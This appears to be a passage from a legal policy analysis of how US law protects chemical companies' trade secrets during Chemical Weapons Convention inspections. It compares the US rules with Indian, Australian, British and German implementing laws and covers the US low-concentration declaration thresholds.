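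Agencies could already withhold trade secrets when they received freedom of information requests, but the law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro (1997) warned its clients in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Potential Effects on U.S. Industry* that agencies did not have to. Section 404 of the Implementation Act, in the U.S. Code, forbids agencies to answer such requests with confidential business information that they acquire under the Convention.

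The chemical industry had asked for this. By 1993 it wanted a clearer exemption from such requests and a simple way to claim compensation. When its lobbyists told senators in 1997 that the treaty would not compromise trade secrets, they were defending the inspection rules, and they had never said that existing American law was enough.

Under Section 404, the government must still give the information to the OPCW and other member states as the Convention requires, to a congressional committee whose chairman or senior minority member asks in writing, and to federal agencies that need it to enforce "any other law". It must also disclose information when the State Department and other agencies together decide that disclosure is in the national interest. The department normally gives the company 30 days' notice, and the agency that wants to disclose the information hears any objections. The company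 learns the outcome at least ten days before the disclosure but cannot veto it. The government can skip the notice if national security or law enforcement requires it.

Sharing with other member states may be the largest gap. Under the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW routinely gives governments the declarations they need to be confident that other members are complying. Each government must respect the secrecy level assigned to those declarations, but the ink maker cannot know how many foreign officials have seen its figures.

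### A say in the facility agreement

Section 302 gives the company some influence over what inspectors will see. The State Department must arrange a facility agreement with the OPCW for every Schedule 2 site unless the owner and the Technical Secretariat agree that it is unnecessary. For plants that handle Schedule 3 or unscheduled chemicals, the department must arrange an agreement if the owner requests one. The department must notify the owner before work on the agreement begins. The owner may then help prepare the US position and, as far as practicable, observe the negotiations.

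American law requires the agreement to list both what inspectors may see and what they may not. The ink maker could propose showing inspectors its storage tanks, its purchase records and the amount of thiodiglycol in each batch, but not its temperature log. The OPCW might well accept, since it can check where the thiodiglycol went without knowing the reactor's temperature.

This protection narrows inspectors' access, but the OPCW agrees to it, so it cannot put the United States in breach of the treaty. The agreement is between the United States and the OPCW, and the company cannot block terms it dislikes. Pillsbury Madison & Sutro also warned that inspectors could demand entry to an excluded area to clear up an ambiguity they had found. An exclusion is therefore reliable on an ordinary visit but much less so once inspectors have a reason for suspicion.

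### Eight kinds of information, with a qualifier

Section 304(e), also in the U.S. Code, begins broadly. Unless a warrant or facility agreement provides otherwise, an inspection may extend to everything on the premises that relates to compliance with the Convention. The section then excludes eight things:

- financial data
- sales and marketing data, except data on shipments
- prices
- personnel data
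- research data
- patent data
- data that the company keeps to comply with environmental or workplace safety rules
- people and vehicles entering the site, and people and private cars leaving it

The exclusions apply "unless required by the Convention", which makes them much weaker. Inspectors do not need the ink maker's payroll or price list, and the Confidentiality Annex already forbids them to request information they do not need. Excluding such records therefore does not hinder verification and gives the company little extra protection.

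The qualifier matters more for records with two uses. An invoice for thiodiglycol is financial data, but it also shows how much the company bought, which inspectors need to know to account for the chemical. The company can black out the price and hand over the rest. Its waste records may exist only to comply with environmental law, but they may also be the best evidence of where the missing thiodiglycol went. If the inspectors cannot complete their calculation without them, the exclusion no longer applies. Even tax papers can be relevant, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* lists them among the documents inspectors may use to confirm who owns a plant.

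In practice, inspectors who want a record that the list excludes have to explain why the Convention requires it. That could lead to disputes, because the Convention does not list every document an inspector may read. But a government that copied the list could not use it to justify withholding something the Convention requires. The ban on exporting samples, unlike the list, makes no exception for what the Convention requires, so it can conflict with the treaty.

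### The visit

Once the OPCW announces an inspection, the ink maker has to identify its own secrets, because the Bureau of Industry and Security will not treat information as confidential during the visit unless the company has pointed it out. This is easier for written declarations, where the Commerce Department has already marked the parts of its forms that ask for confidential information (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). At the plant, nobody from the government is likely to know that the setting on a temperature dial is a secret worth millions of dollars. The company can ask the escort team to come early and help it prepare.

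The ink maker covers the dial, switches the control room screens to show tank levels and gives the inspectors a summary of the thiodiglycol in each batch. Real companies have taken similar steps. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Jack Brock of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, described the first seven American companies to be inspected (Brock (2000), in *Arms Control*). One moved barrels of unrelated chemicals into a storeroom, another covered labels on pipes, and a third hid its procedures manuals. Some wrote summaries because their raw production data would have revealed secrets.

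The companies told Brock that they had protected their information and still satisfied the inspectors. But the first inspection had taken place only four months earlier, and a stolen process can take much longer to appear in a competitor's product. The summaries make verification less reliable, because a company that was diverting chemicals could write a false one. Inspectors can reduce that risk by comparing the summary with the original entries for a few randomly chosen batches.

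The escort rules address two worries. According to Brock, an FBI agent accompanies the inspectors for counterintelligence, so the agent watches for spies among them. Congress later dropped this requirement at plants that destroy chemical weapons. The ban on escorts from the Environmental Protection Agency and OSHA protects the company from its own government.

That ban is weaker than it looks, because section 404 requires the government to share information with other agencies that enforce federal law. If an escort notices that the ink maker is pouring solvent into a river, the Environmental Protection Agency could learn of it from the escort team the next day, even though no environmental official is allowed at the inspection.

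### Prosecuting a leak

Suppose an inspector works out the order in which the ink maker adds chemicals to its reactor and sells that information to a foreign competitor. Under section 404, an American official who wilfully disclosed protected information could go to prison for up to five years and forfeit property. A sentence at the end of the section extends its provisions to "employees of the Technical Secretariat".

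The extension is badly drafted. The offence covers information that the US government has acquired and may not release under the Freedom of Information Act. An inspector gathers information for the OPCW, which is not subject to that act, so a defence lawyer would argue that the offence does not apply to inspectors. The prosecutor would reply that Congress must have meant the extension to have some effect. The forfeiture clause has a plainer mistake. It refers to a section of the criminal code that, in the text Congress passed, protects people who carry pepper spray. According to an editorial note in the U.S. Code, Congress probably meant the section before it.

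Immunity is a bigger obstacle. The Convention protects inspectors from prosecution for what they do in their official functions, even after they leave the country, and only the Director-General can waive that protection. Because the Implementation Act is later than the treaty, a prosecutor could argue that it overrides the inspector's immunity in an American court. But section 404 does not mention immunity, so judges would probably interpret it consistently with the treaty and apply the penalty to an inspector only after a waiver. The prosecutor's better argument is that immunity does not cover selling secrets, because that is not part of an inspector's official functions.

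Even a waiver of immunity would not bring the inspector to New Jersey. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a waiver has little effect unless a government willing to prosecute has the suspect in custody. Withholding American dues under the Senate's Condition 16 would put pressure on the OPCW, but not on the country where the inspector lives.

A good reason not to make such prosecutions easy is that a government hiding chemical weapons could accuse an honest inspector of espionage to frighten the rest of the team. If the United States could jail inspectors under its secrecy law without a waiver, Iran could claim the same power.

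### Trade secrets as property

Imprisoning the inspector would not compensate the ink maker, and the inspector probably could not afford to. The OPCW is immune from lawsuits and accepts no liability for its staff, so the company would have to seek compensation from the US government. It could sue under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use.

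The Supreme Court had held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that a trade secret can be property of this kind. To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data about them. A 1978 law let the agency publish some of the data and use them to assess competitors' products. The Court reasoned that a trade secret is valuable because its owner can keep others from using it, so disclosure can destroy the property even if the owner still has the information. But the company also needed a reasonable expectation of secrecy. Monsanto had that expectation for data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality, but not for data it submitted later, because by then it knew the new rules.

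The ink maker resembles Monsanto in the earlier period, since section 404 guarantees that the government will keep its information confidential. Its claim would be weaker if the State Department disclosed the information in the national interest, because companies can see from section 404 that this could happen. On the other hand, the law requires the ink maker to report its chemicals, while Monsanto chose to submit data in return for permission to sell pesticides.

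*Monsanto* concerned disclosure by an American agency, and lawyers disagreed about whether the US government also "takes" property when an international inspector steals it. Some held that the government bears no responsibility for a foreigner who breaks the rules, while others held that it should answer for the harm because it forces companies to admit the inspectors. Congress settled the matter in section 103 by treating action under the Convention as action by the United States for a public purpose. Congress also gave up sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody may sue the government without its consent.

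### Making the government pay

Suppose the ink maker's method is worth $10 million. Fourteen months after the inspection, a foreign company starts selling the same ingredient at a price that would be impossible without the method. The ink maker must tell the State Department that it intends to sue, then wait a year while diplomats seek redress. It can then take its claim to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears cases about money the government owes.

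The ink maker must first establish a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to win if the government offered none in reply. The evidence must indicate that something an OPCW official or inspector did, or failed to do, led to the unauthorised disclosure of the company's method. The court considers the value and significance of the information, how available it already was, how far it rests on patents or trade secrets, and whether the technology emerged elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection.

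The last of these factors helps the company most. The Office of Technology Assessment had noted that a company often learns of a theft only when a competitor releases a cheap product, and can rarely prove who was responsible. Section 103 lets the court treat the timing of that product as evidence.

The burden then shifts to the government to disprove the claim. This is difficult because it cannot compel its best witness, the inspector, to testify. It could use the escorts' notes to show that the dial was covered throughout the visit, or find a former employee of the ink maker who now works for the competitor. In a 1992 survey, current or former employees were involved in 37 percent of the espionage incidents that chemical companies reported. Only 11 chemical companies replied, but the figure suggests that inspectors would seldom be the only suspects.

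The Office of Technology Assessment had suggested requiring the company to show that inspectors were more likely than not to blame. It feared that a lower standard would make the government "an insurer of last resort" for secrets that companies lost in other ways. Congress came closer to the low standard, so if the government cannot disprove the ink maker's claim, the Treasury pays the company $10 million.

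The company can also sue the government in a district court for a tort, a civil wrong such as theft, but section 103 does not shift the burden of proof in that suit. It can sue the foreign competitor too. However, the claim for a taking covers only actions by OPCW and American officials. If an official in another member state leaked the ink maker's declaration, the Treasury would owe nothing under that provision.

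Congress could have spread the cost more widely through a proposed international trust fund, which would have given every member a financial interest in preventing leaks. Australia seems to have chosen not to pay at all, since its implementing law (Australian Government (1994)) has a section headed "Australia not liable for acts or omissions of Organization".

### Recovering the money

After paying, the United States tries to get its $10 million back, and section 103 gives it harsh means of doing so. Sanctions on the inspector last at least ten years, and they also apply to any foreign person or company that knowingly helped or encouraged the leak. The government must block their assets in the United States, stop American banks from lending to them, refuse to sell them arms and deny landing rights to their aircraft. The State Department must also refuse visas to an inspector who leaked the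 secret wilfully, and to the inspector's spouse and young children.

Sanctions on a government that knowingly encouraged the leak last at least five years. They end arms sales and most foreign aid, and require the United States to oppose loans to that country from international lenders. The President may waive the sanctions to protect national security. A person, company or country that repays the full amount can have its sanctions suspended.

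The rules for individuals are hard to defend. The sanctions follow automatically once a court holds the United States liable for an inspector's actions, even though the inspector is not a party to that case. The government may have lost only because it could not prove that the inspector was innocent. Section 103 does not let the President waive the penalty for an individual, and few inspectors could repay $10 million. An inspector who knew this might ask fewer questions at American plants, so even a protection that operates only after a leak could weaken inspections a little.

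The treaty's own remedies are much milder. The Director-General must investigate if a member state alleges a leak, but a company has no such right and would have to persuade its government to complain. The American rules compare with the Confidentiality Annex as follows:

| Matter | Implementation Act | Confidentiality Annex | Does the American rule narrow access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Excludes eight kinds of information unless the Convention requires them | Inspectors may request only what they need | Slightly |
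| Facility agreement | The company may help to prepare it and observe the talks | The agreement must cover areas, records and samples | Yes, if the OPCW agrees |
| Release of files | No release under the Freedom of Information Act, with exceptions | Release with the consent of the state concerned, or under strict procedures | No |
| Punishment | Up to five years in prison | Discipline, and a possible waiver of immunity | No |
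| Compensation | The US Treasury pays | The OPCW is not liable | No |
| Recovery | Sanctions of at least ten years on persons and five on states | None | No |

### Has anyone claimed a loss?

The President's annual report to Congress on inspections must also name any company that claims to have lost trade secrets, and describe how the alleged loss happened and how the government responded. Section 309, in the U.S. Code, calls for both a classified and an unclassified version. Even the unclassified reports do not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot check whether any company has made a claim.

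No well-known lawsuit has tested section 103 either. The Bureau of Industry and Security had marked its hundredth industry inspection by about January 2009, so the lack of lawsuits is some evidence that inspectors have not been stealing secrets on a large scale. But a company might have suspected a theft and kept quiet to avoid alarming its customers, or might never have connected a competitor's new product with an inspection years earlier. The OPCW's best-known leak was of internal documents about its investigation of an attack in Douma, Syria, not of a company's secrets.

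## Did other laws repeat these protections?

India repeated the two American protections that conflict most directly with the Convention: the ban on sending samples abroad and the government's right to refuse an inspection. Australia, Britain and Germany adopted neither, though each limits inspectors in other ways. India probably copied the sample ban from the United States, but there is little evidence that American law influenced much other legislation.

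### India: a strong state and exposed firms

*The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000*, as published by India's National Authority (NACWC), became law in August 2000, and most of it took effect in July 2005. Section 19 lets OPCW inspectors interview staff, demand relevant records, and draw samples and test them at the plant. They may also photograph an object or building if a question about it remains open, and they have any other right that the Convention provides. An Indian official accompanies them and sits in on interviews. Inspectors do not need the firm's consent or a judge's approval.

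The section then removes one of the Convention's rights by forbidding samples to be sent for analysis to "any laboratory situated outside the territory of India". The American act likewise bans sending them to "any laboratory outside the territory of the United States". Both bans cover routine and challenge inspections, and neither makes an exception for a firm that wants a foreign laboratory to clear its name.

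The ban could cause India more trouble than it causes the United States. In March 2026, only one of India's two designated laboratories had grades high enough to receive samples. If inspectors had wanted off-site analysis of an Indian sample that month, India would have had to break either its own law or the treaty's two-laboratory rule.

Section 4 lets the central government deny a request to inspect a "Chemical Weapons Production Facility" if it considers the inspection contrary to India's national security or economic interests. These grounds are wider than the American ones, which are limited to national security, but the power applies to very few sites, while the American power covers "any facility". The Convention uses the term for buildings and equipment designed or used to make chemical weapons at any time since 1946, so a dye works does not qualify. If Pakistan accused India of running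 a secret nerve agent plant, India could hardly invoke section 4 without conceding that the site was a chemical weapons production facility, unless Indian courts stretched the term to include alleged facilities.

The power still conflicts with the treaty, which subjects such facilities to especially close supervision until their owner destroys or converts them. But the conflict now matters little in practice, because India finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2009 and there is no public record of the government using section 4.

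Indian firms have much less protection than the Indian state. Under the act's chapter on *Offences and Penalties*, anyone who delays or obstructs an inspector faces between one year and life in prison, the same range as for making chemical weapons. The American act sets a maximum of one year for the same conduct. In India, the managers of a guilty company are also personally liable unless they show they did not know of the offence or took proper care to prevent it. The main safeguard is that the central government must approve any prosecution.

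If a firm refuses entry, Indian officials can ask a magistrate for a search warrant, but they often do not need one. An authorised officer who has reason to believe that a building holds evidence of an offence under the act may enter by day without a warrant and break down the door. The officer may also enter at night if waiting for a warrant would give someone time to hide the evidence, but must first record the reasons in writing.

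The act has not kept inspectors out of ordinary plants. NACWC's *Verification* (2024) counts 383 inspections of Indian industry up to June 2024, only 26 of them before 2006. The law was not the only reason for the increase, since more than half of all the inspections were at plants that make unscheduled chemicals, which the OPCW rarely inspected in the early years.

### Australia: a warrant without suspicion of a crime

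Australia passed its *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994* four years before Congress passed the American law. In the version in force in June 2014, inspectors need either the occupier's consent or a magistrate's warrant, much as in the United States. But the magistrate applies the same test to routine and challenge inspections. An official must show on oath that using the inspection powers is "reasonably necessary" for the purpose of the inspection. In a challenge inspection, that purpose is to help the OPCW's inspectors do what the Convention entitles them to do.

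Suppose the paint company accused of storing mustard agent had its warehouse in Adelaide rather than Ohio. Even if the accusing state kept its evidence secret, an Australian official could probably get a warrant for the inspection by telling a magistrate that another member state had requested it, that the OPCW's Executive Council had not blocked it, and that the company would not let the inspectors in. To search the warehouse for evidence of a crime, Australian officials would need a different warrant, which requires reasonable grounds for suspecting that the evidence is there. Congress, by contrast, made the OPCW's access depend on the standard for a criminal search.

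A minister must also declare the visit to be a challenge inspection before anyone can use these powers. The act says only that the minister "may" do so, which on its own might have let a minister block an inspection by not declaring it. Section 95 limits that discretion. It requires everyone who exercises a power or discretion under the act to have regard to Australia's obligations under the Convention, and forbids them to exercise it in a way that is inconsistent with those obligations. A minister who kept inspectors out would therefore have trouble defending the decision under Australian law as well as under the treaty.

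The act still protects firms. Inspectors must work in the least intrusive way that achieves their purpose. If a site has no facility agreement, they must work with Australian officials to revise their plan to protect places and information unrelated to chemical weapons, as far as the Convention's rules on managed access justify. The accusing state may send an observer to a challenge inspection, but the occupier can have the observer excluded from all or part of the site. This reduces the risk that the accusing state will spy on the firm, while leaving the OPCW's own team free to work.

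Australian firms also get better protection for secrets they don't point out. In New Jersey, the ink maker has to tell officials that the setting on its temperature dial is confidential. In Australia, whatever an official learns about a firm during an inspection counts as confidential unless it was already public or the firm has said it does not mind publication. Breaking this rule can bring two years in prison.

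Section 49 offers a milder alternative to a challenge inspection. When another member state has doubts about a site, Australian officials may examine it with inspectors from that state if the occupier consents. That state can then see the site without making a formal accusation, and the OPCW does not need to send a team.

### Britain and Germany

Under Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, a minister rather than a judge authorises inspections. The authorisation describes the area, names the inspectors and gives them all the access that the Convention's Verification Annex allows. Police may use reasonable force to help them. Nobody may challenge the authorisation in court until the inspection is over. Hersey and Ventura thought a similar ban on injunctions in an early American bill was unconstitutional, but British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament.

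In Britain, inspectors' samples are "inviolable" and exempt from customs duties, which rules out requiring the samples to stay in the country. A firm that obstructs an inspection faces only a fine, and the government may reimburse a firm's inspection costs.

The British act does not mention a right to refuse an inspection. But it says that the minister "may" issue an authorisation, and its inspection provisions contain nothing like Australia's section 95, so a British government could keep inspectors out by not signing one. Unlike the American law, the act does not name national security as a sufficient reason to refuse, so other countries have no British clause to copy.

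Germany's constitution protects homes and, to a lesser degree, business premises. To address this, the government's bill of April 1994, *Entwurf eines Ausführungsgesetzes zu dem Übereinkommen vom 13. Januar 1993* (Deutscher Bundestag, 1994), distinguishes between entering a building and searching it. Under the bill, owners must tolerate inspections, and in a challenge inspection this duty extends to the owner of any land or rooms. An owner can object and sue, but the inspection continues in the meantime.

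Inspectors could therefore enter the paint warehouse and look around without a court order. To search it for anything the company had hidden, they would need an order from a regional court, based on facts suggesting that the search would produce evidence of a treaty breach. In an emergency, the head of the German escort team could give the order instead. This test resembles the American standard of probable cause, but it applies only to the search, so a German judge who found the evidence too weak would narrow the inspection, whereas an American judge would have to refuse the inspectors entry.

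The bill lets inspectors send samples to outside laboratories chosen by the OPCW. Either the firm or the head of the escort team can consent to sampling, so a firm cannot prevent it alone. The act has been in force since the Convention took effect. A German amending law of February 2024, published in the federal law gazette as *Gesetz zur Änderung des Ausführungsgesetzes zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen sowie außenwirtschaftlicher Vorschriften*, allows inspectors to analyse samples near the site as well as on it. It also requires firms that handle the more sensitive scheduled chemicals to prepare a yearly balance of quantities, which should make the inspectors' calculations easier. In urgent cases inspectors may examine private vehicles leaving a suspected site, although the Convention exempts private cars.

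Germany's 1994 bill gives firms one protection that is stronger than the American version and one that is similar. The government must get a firm's consent before it concludes a facility agreement that the treaty does not demand, while an American firm can only help to prepare one. The bill also makes Germany liable for harm that inspectors cause, as if they were German officials. The ink maker could therefore seek compensation in Germany too, but the burden of proof would not shift to the government as it does under the American law. Australia does not accept liability for harm that inspectors cause.

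### Common protections and rare ones

The table compares the main rules. The German entries follow the 1994 bill.

| Country | Entry without consent | Samples abroad | Right to refuse | Penalties for leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Judge's warrant, with probable cause for a challenge inspection | Forbidden | President, for any facility | Up to five years in prison |
| India | No warrant needed for an inspection | Forbidden | Government, for chemical weapons production facilities | One year to life in prison |
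| Australia | Magistrate's warrant if the inspection is reasonably necessary | No ban | None | Up to two years in prison |
| Britain | Minister's authorisation | No ban | None stated | Criminal offence |
| Germany | Duty to admit inspectors, with a judge's order for a search | Allowed | None | General criminal law on official secrets |

Managed access, facility agreements and official escorts are common because the Convention provides for them. Secrecy rules are just as common, though their penalties vary widely. A country can adopt all of these without reducing inspectors' rights under the Convention.

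Warrants are common but far from universal. Ireland's *Chemical Weapons Act, 1997* also allows officials to force their way in only with a warrant. The differences between the laws mostly follow each country's constitutional traditions, as the Convention's Article VII allows. Among these countries, only the United States requires evidence of a crime before inspectors can enter a site in a challenge inspection. The American and German laws both provide for compensating firms, but of these laws, only the American one provides for sanctions on inspectors and their families.

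Among the few countries compared here, the ban on exporting samples and an explicit right to refuse appear only in the laws of the United States and India. The comparison is not representative, and some other members' laws may contain similar clauses.

### Did India copy the United States?

The Australian, British and German laws are evidence that governments with large chemical industries were willing to legislate without a sample ban. All three predate the Senate's conditions of April 1997, however, so they cannot show whether other countries followed the American example. India's act is a better test because it came more than three years after the Senate's ban and almost two years after the Implementation Act.

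The evidence of copying is strongest for the sample ban. The treaty contains no such rule, and the wording and timing are both consistent with copying. India had also been watching American practice. Smithson reports that Indian officials objected to inspectors weighing containers of chemical agent after India, as a member of the Executive Council, had seen a US facility agreement with a similar restriction.

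The rest of the Indian act suggests that its drafters borrowed freely from other laws. Britain makes it an offence to refuse a request meant to help with "the conduct of that inspection in accordance with the verification annex". India's section 21 uses almost exactly the same words. In the British text, "that inspection" refers to one mentioned at the start of the section, but the Indian section mentions no earlier inspection, so the phrase looks copied from another country's law. The search powers follow India's own narcotics act of 1985 almost clause by clause.

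Indian drafters who took an offence from British law could easily have taken a sample ban from American law. They could also have found the British wording in another Commonwealth law, and by 1998 handbooks compared national statutes and offered model clauses. Copying is the most likely explanation for the sample ban, but it is unproven without drafting papers or an admission from an Indian official.

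It is less certain that India borrowed section 4 from American law. The idea of refusing an inspection on national security grounds is American, and both laws refer to a power to "deny" a "request". But India added economic interests as grounds and restricted the power to one kind of facility, so its drafters at least rewrote the clause for their own purposes. A third similarity is that India's section 51 lets the government exempt mixtures with low enough concentrations of certain chemicals, and American law also exempts some mixtures. This is weak evidence of borrowing, because the Convention itself allows members to leave out low concentrations.

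India also had a reason to want the same terms as the United States. It has long objected to arms treaties that impose different duties on different countries, above all the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the United States could keep inspectors' samples from leaving the country, Indian officials would have found it hard to explain to their parliament why India should not do the same.

Tucker wrote in 2001 that India and Russia had "initiated steps to duplicate" the American exemptions. That was true of India, whose parliament had already passed its act, but Tucker cited no Russian law. Russia has no single statute like India's. It passed a law on the destruction of chemical weapons in May 1997 and another to ratify the Convention that November, and it relies on its criminal code and government decrees for much of the rest. No well-known Russian law bans the export of samples or gives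 the president a right to refuse inspections. Such a law would have less effect than in the United States, because the Russian constitution gives treaties priority over conflicting statutes. Tucker may have meant a proposal that was never adopted or an unpublished internal rule.

Smithson's evidence is also limited. The report that two governments had told Bustani they would copy the sample ban came from a May 1998 New York Times article, published before the Implementation Act passed. Smithson does not name the governments. One may have been India, and if so, the report and the Indian act should count as one example of copying.

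There is better evidence that other countries copied how American officials behaved during inspections. Inspectors attach tamperproof tags to chemical munitions so that they can choose some for sampling and keep track of the rest. American officials argued for tagging only a few. According to Smithson, Russia and South Korea then gave almost word for word the same reasons for limiting tagging and sampling at their own military sites. Smithson relied partly on anonymous interviews and strongly opposed the American exemptions, but was specific about what the two governments repeated. A government can adopt an argument during an inspection without having to pass a law.

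Other governments also devised restrictions independently of the United States. Germany, France and Japan pushed for a rule that lets host officials photocopy inspectors' notebooks, although the OPCW's legal adviser considered the notebooks inviolable. German diplomats tried to limit what inspectors could take away even though Germany's law may be more favorable to inspectors than America's.

### The same pattern for nuclear inspectors

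Congress repeated much of the 1998 law when it legislated for inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's "additional protocols" are agreements that give its inspectors more information and access to more places, so that they can look for undeclared nuclear work. The United States signed one in 1998, and Congress passed the United States Additional Protocol Implementation Act in December 2006 as part of the law that opened the way to nuclear trade with India.

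Article 1 of the protocol itself lets the United States exclude any case in which the IAEA would gain access to activities of direct national security significance, or to related places and information. A refusal on those grounds is therefore lawful under the protocol, whereas a refusal under section 307 of the chemical weapons law would breach the Convention. The 2006 act also keeps Defense and Energy Department sites of direct national security significance off the US list of declared places.

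This exclusion weakens IAEA inspections less than the same clause would weaken OPCW inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States as a nuclear-weapon state, so inspectors do not need to verify that it has no nuclear weapons. The United States accepted the protocol voluntarily, largely to encourage other countries to accept one and to show that its own industry would bear similar burdens. Countries without nuclear weapons do not get the exclusion. Every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has given up chemical weapons, so an exception for one member could hide what inspectors are looking for.

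For private firms, Congress reused much of the 1998 text. An owner may again withhold consent "for any reason or no reason", and the government may seek an administrative warrant from a judge without the owner present. Inspectors may not see financial, pricing, personnel or research data, among other records, unless the protocol requires it. Congress again barred officials from the Environmental Protection Agency and OSHA from inspections, and extended the ban to mine safety officials. Information that firms report is exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act.

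The warrant rules are more flexible than those for chemical plants. They have no equivalent of the criminal warrant for challenge inspections. Under the protocol, inspectors already at a site may sometimes give only two hours' notice before seeing another part of it. A court might not be able to issue a warrant in that time, so Congress let the government enter without consent or a warrant in such cases, as far as the Fourth Amendment permits.

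The Senate had rejected a ban on inspectors from certain countries in 1997, but Congress also included one in this act. It bars nationals of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism from inspecting American sites. Such a ban interferes little with verification, because the IAEA can send other inspectors.

The 2006 act does not repeat the requirement that samples stay in the country, but it makes them hard to take. Nuclear inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths to collect microscopic particles, which can reveal what kind of uranium or plutonium someone has handled there, even after thorough cleaning. Before they can do this, the President must determine, and report to Congress, that the sampling is necessary to improve the IAEA's ability to detect undeclared nuclear activities in a country without nuclear weapons, and that it will not expose anything of direct national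 security significance.

It is hard to see how wiping surfaces for samples at an American site could help the IAEA find a secret plant abroad, except by making other governments more willing to allow sampling. Congress anticipated that argument and ruled it out in Section 254, under which sampling does not count as necessary merely because it would set a good example of cooperation or build political support for sampling elsewhere.

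## Which plants escaped inspection, and how much did verification lose overall?

American plants escape routine inspection if they handle listed chemicals only in mixtures below a concentration set by Congress, which is 80 percent for Schedule 3 chemicals. This exemption has probably prevented few inspections, because the OPCW's budget limits the number of visits more than the number of declared plants does. The best-documented damage came from delay, since the United States declared none of its chemical industry for three years after the treaty took effect. The warrant rule for challenge inspections and the President's right to refuse them could do much more harm, but nobody has tested either yet.

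### The 80 percent rule

Many ordinary products contain a scheduled chemical, and inspecting every factory that makes such products would be pointless. The Convention therefore generally exempts low-concentration mixtures from declaration. It requires declarations only where someone could easily recover enough of the chemical to pose a risk, and it left the member states to agree on what percentage counts as low.

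Congress set its own percentages before they had done so. Section 402 of the Implementation Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Prohibition relating to low concentrations of Schedules 2 and 3 chemicals*, exempts people in the United States from reports and routine inspections for any substance that contains less than 10 percent of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical. According to Smithson, American officials and industry representatives had already agreed informally with other governments and the Technical Secretariat that 30 percent was a suitable limit. She considered 80 percent a high concentration by any reasonable standard.

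The other members soon settled the matter differently. In July 1999, the OPCW noted in its *Guidelines for Provisions Regarding Scheduled Chemicals in Low Concentrations* (1999) that states were applying different national rules, which could make declarations and inspections uneven. The following May, in its *Guidelines Regarding Low Concentration Limits for Declarations* (2000), it exempted mixtures with 30 percent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical from declaration and asked every member to apply that limit by January 2002.

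The United States still had an 80 percent concentration threshold for Schedule 3 chemicals in July 2026, according to the eCFR's *Annual declaration requirements for plant sites that produce a Schedule 3 chemical*. The Commerce Department considered lowering it to 30 percent in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Impact of Reducing the Mixture Concentration Threshold* (2011), and asked companies what the change would cost them. But it acknowledged that Congress would first have to amend section 402.

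The rules for Schedule 2 are closer to the international ones. That schedule has two main parts: 2A for toxic chemicals and 2B for precursors such as thiodiglycol. The limits compare as follows:

| Chemical in the mixture | The OPCW asks for a declaration | Section 402 forbids requiring one | US regulations count the chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2A | Above 10 percent, or above 1 percent for large annual amounts | Below 10 percent | At 10 percent or more |
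| Schedule 2B | Above 30 percent | Below 10 percent | At 30 percent or more |
| Schedule 3 | Above 30 percent | Below 80 percent | At 80 percent or more |

The American limit for Schedule 2A was 30 percent until July 2023. The OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2A and 2A\* Chemicals* (2009) set a stricter international limit, and the United States took more than 13 years to move towards it. Even then, it could lower its own limit only to 10 percent.

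The remaining gap concerns large quantities of weak mixtures. Perfluoroisobutene, or PFIB, is a poisonous waste product of making the building blocks of fluorinated plastics. Suppose an American plant produces two tonnes of it a year in an 8 percent mixture. The OPCW's guidelines call for a declaration, because two tonnes is above the one-tonne limit for weak mixtures of PFIB. American law does not require one. The practical loss is probably small. The Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2023), which announced the new limit, points out that plants of this kind are already open to inspection because of the unscheduled chemicals they make.

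The announcement also matters for the dispute over Schedule 3, because the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the new limit as carrying out a treaty obligation "to the extent permitted by" the Implementation Act. A defender of the 80 percent rule could cite the fact that the OPCW only "requested" members to adopt its guidelines, but the Convention itself makes the duty to declare a mixture depend on them. The guidelines use almost the same wording for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3, so if following them is an obligation for PFIB, a Schedule 2 chemical, it is hard to see why it would be optional for phosphorus trichloride, a Schedule 3 chemical.

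Congress also exempted unscheduled organic chemicals that arise as incidental by-products or waste, mainly to spare paper manufacturers. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics objected that the wording was too broad and would rule out an effective, unintrusive way of taking samples.

### A 60 percent mixture

Suppose a company in Louisiana makes triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical used in detergents and cosmetics that can also be turned into nitrogen mustard, a blister agent. Its reactor combines ethylene oxide with ammonia and produces 450 tonnes a year of a mixture that is 60 percent triethanolamine. The company sells the mixture without purifying it.

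The plant thus makes 270 tonnes of triethanolamine a year. Under the OPCW's guidelines all of it counts, because its concentration of 60 percent is above the 30 percent limit. That puts the plant well over the 30 tonnes at which it must declare itself and the 200 tonnes at which inspectors may visit. An identical plant in Britain, which applies the 30 percent limit, would have to accept inspectors. In Louisiana none of the triethanolamine counts. The plant's other 180 tonnes of output are related chemicals that appear on no schedule, just short of the 200 tonnes that would require a declaration for a different reason.

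Manufacturers routinely separate these compounds by distillation, so someone who wants the pure chemical could get it from a 60 percent mixture without much difficulty. But American regulations treat purification in the same plant as part of production, which makes the rule harder to exploit. If the company distilled its triethanolamine to 85 percent, it would have to count it. This would be true even if it later diluted the product, because the plant would already have made it at the higher concentration.

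The exemption also applies to a substance, not to a whole factory. Large chemical sites make many things, so most would probably still have to declare another substance. Small plants with few products, like the one in Louisiana, are the most likely to escape inspection.

Section 402 could make a warrant for a challenge inspection harder to get, although it does not exempt anyone from one. When a company hides a chemical it should have declared, the government can use that violation as probable cause. The Louisiana company has no duty to declare its mixture, so its failure to declare it is not a violation the government could use.

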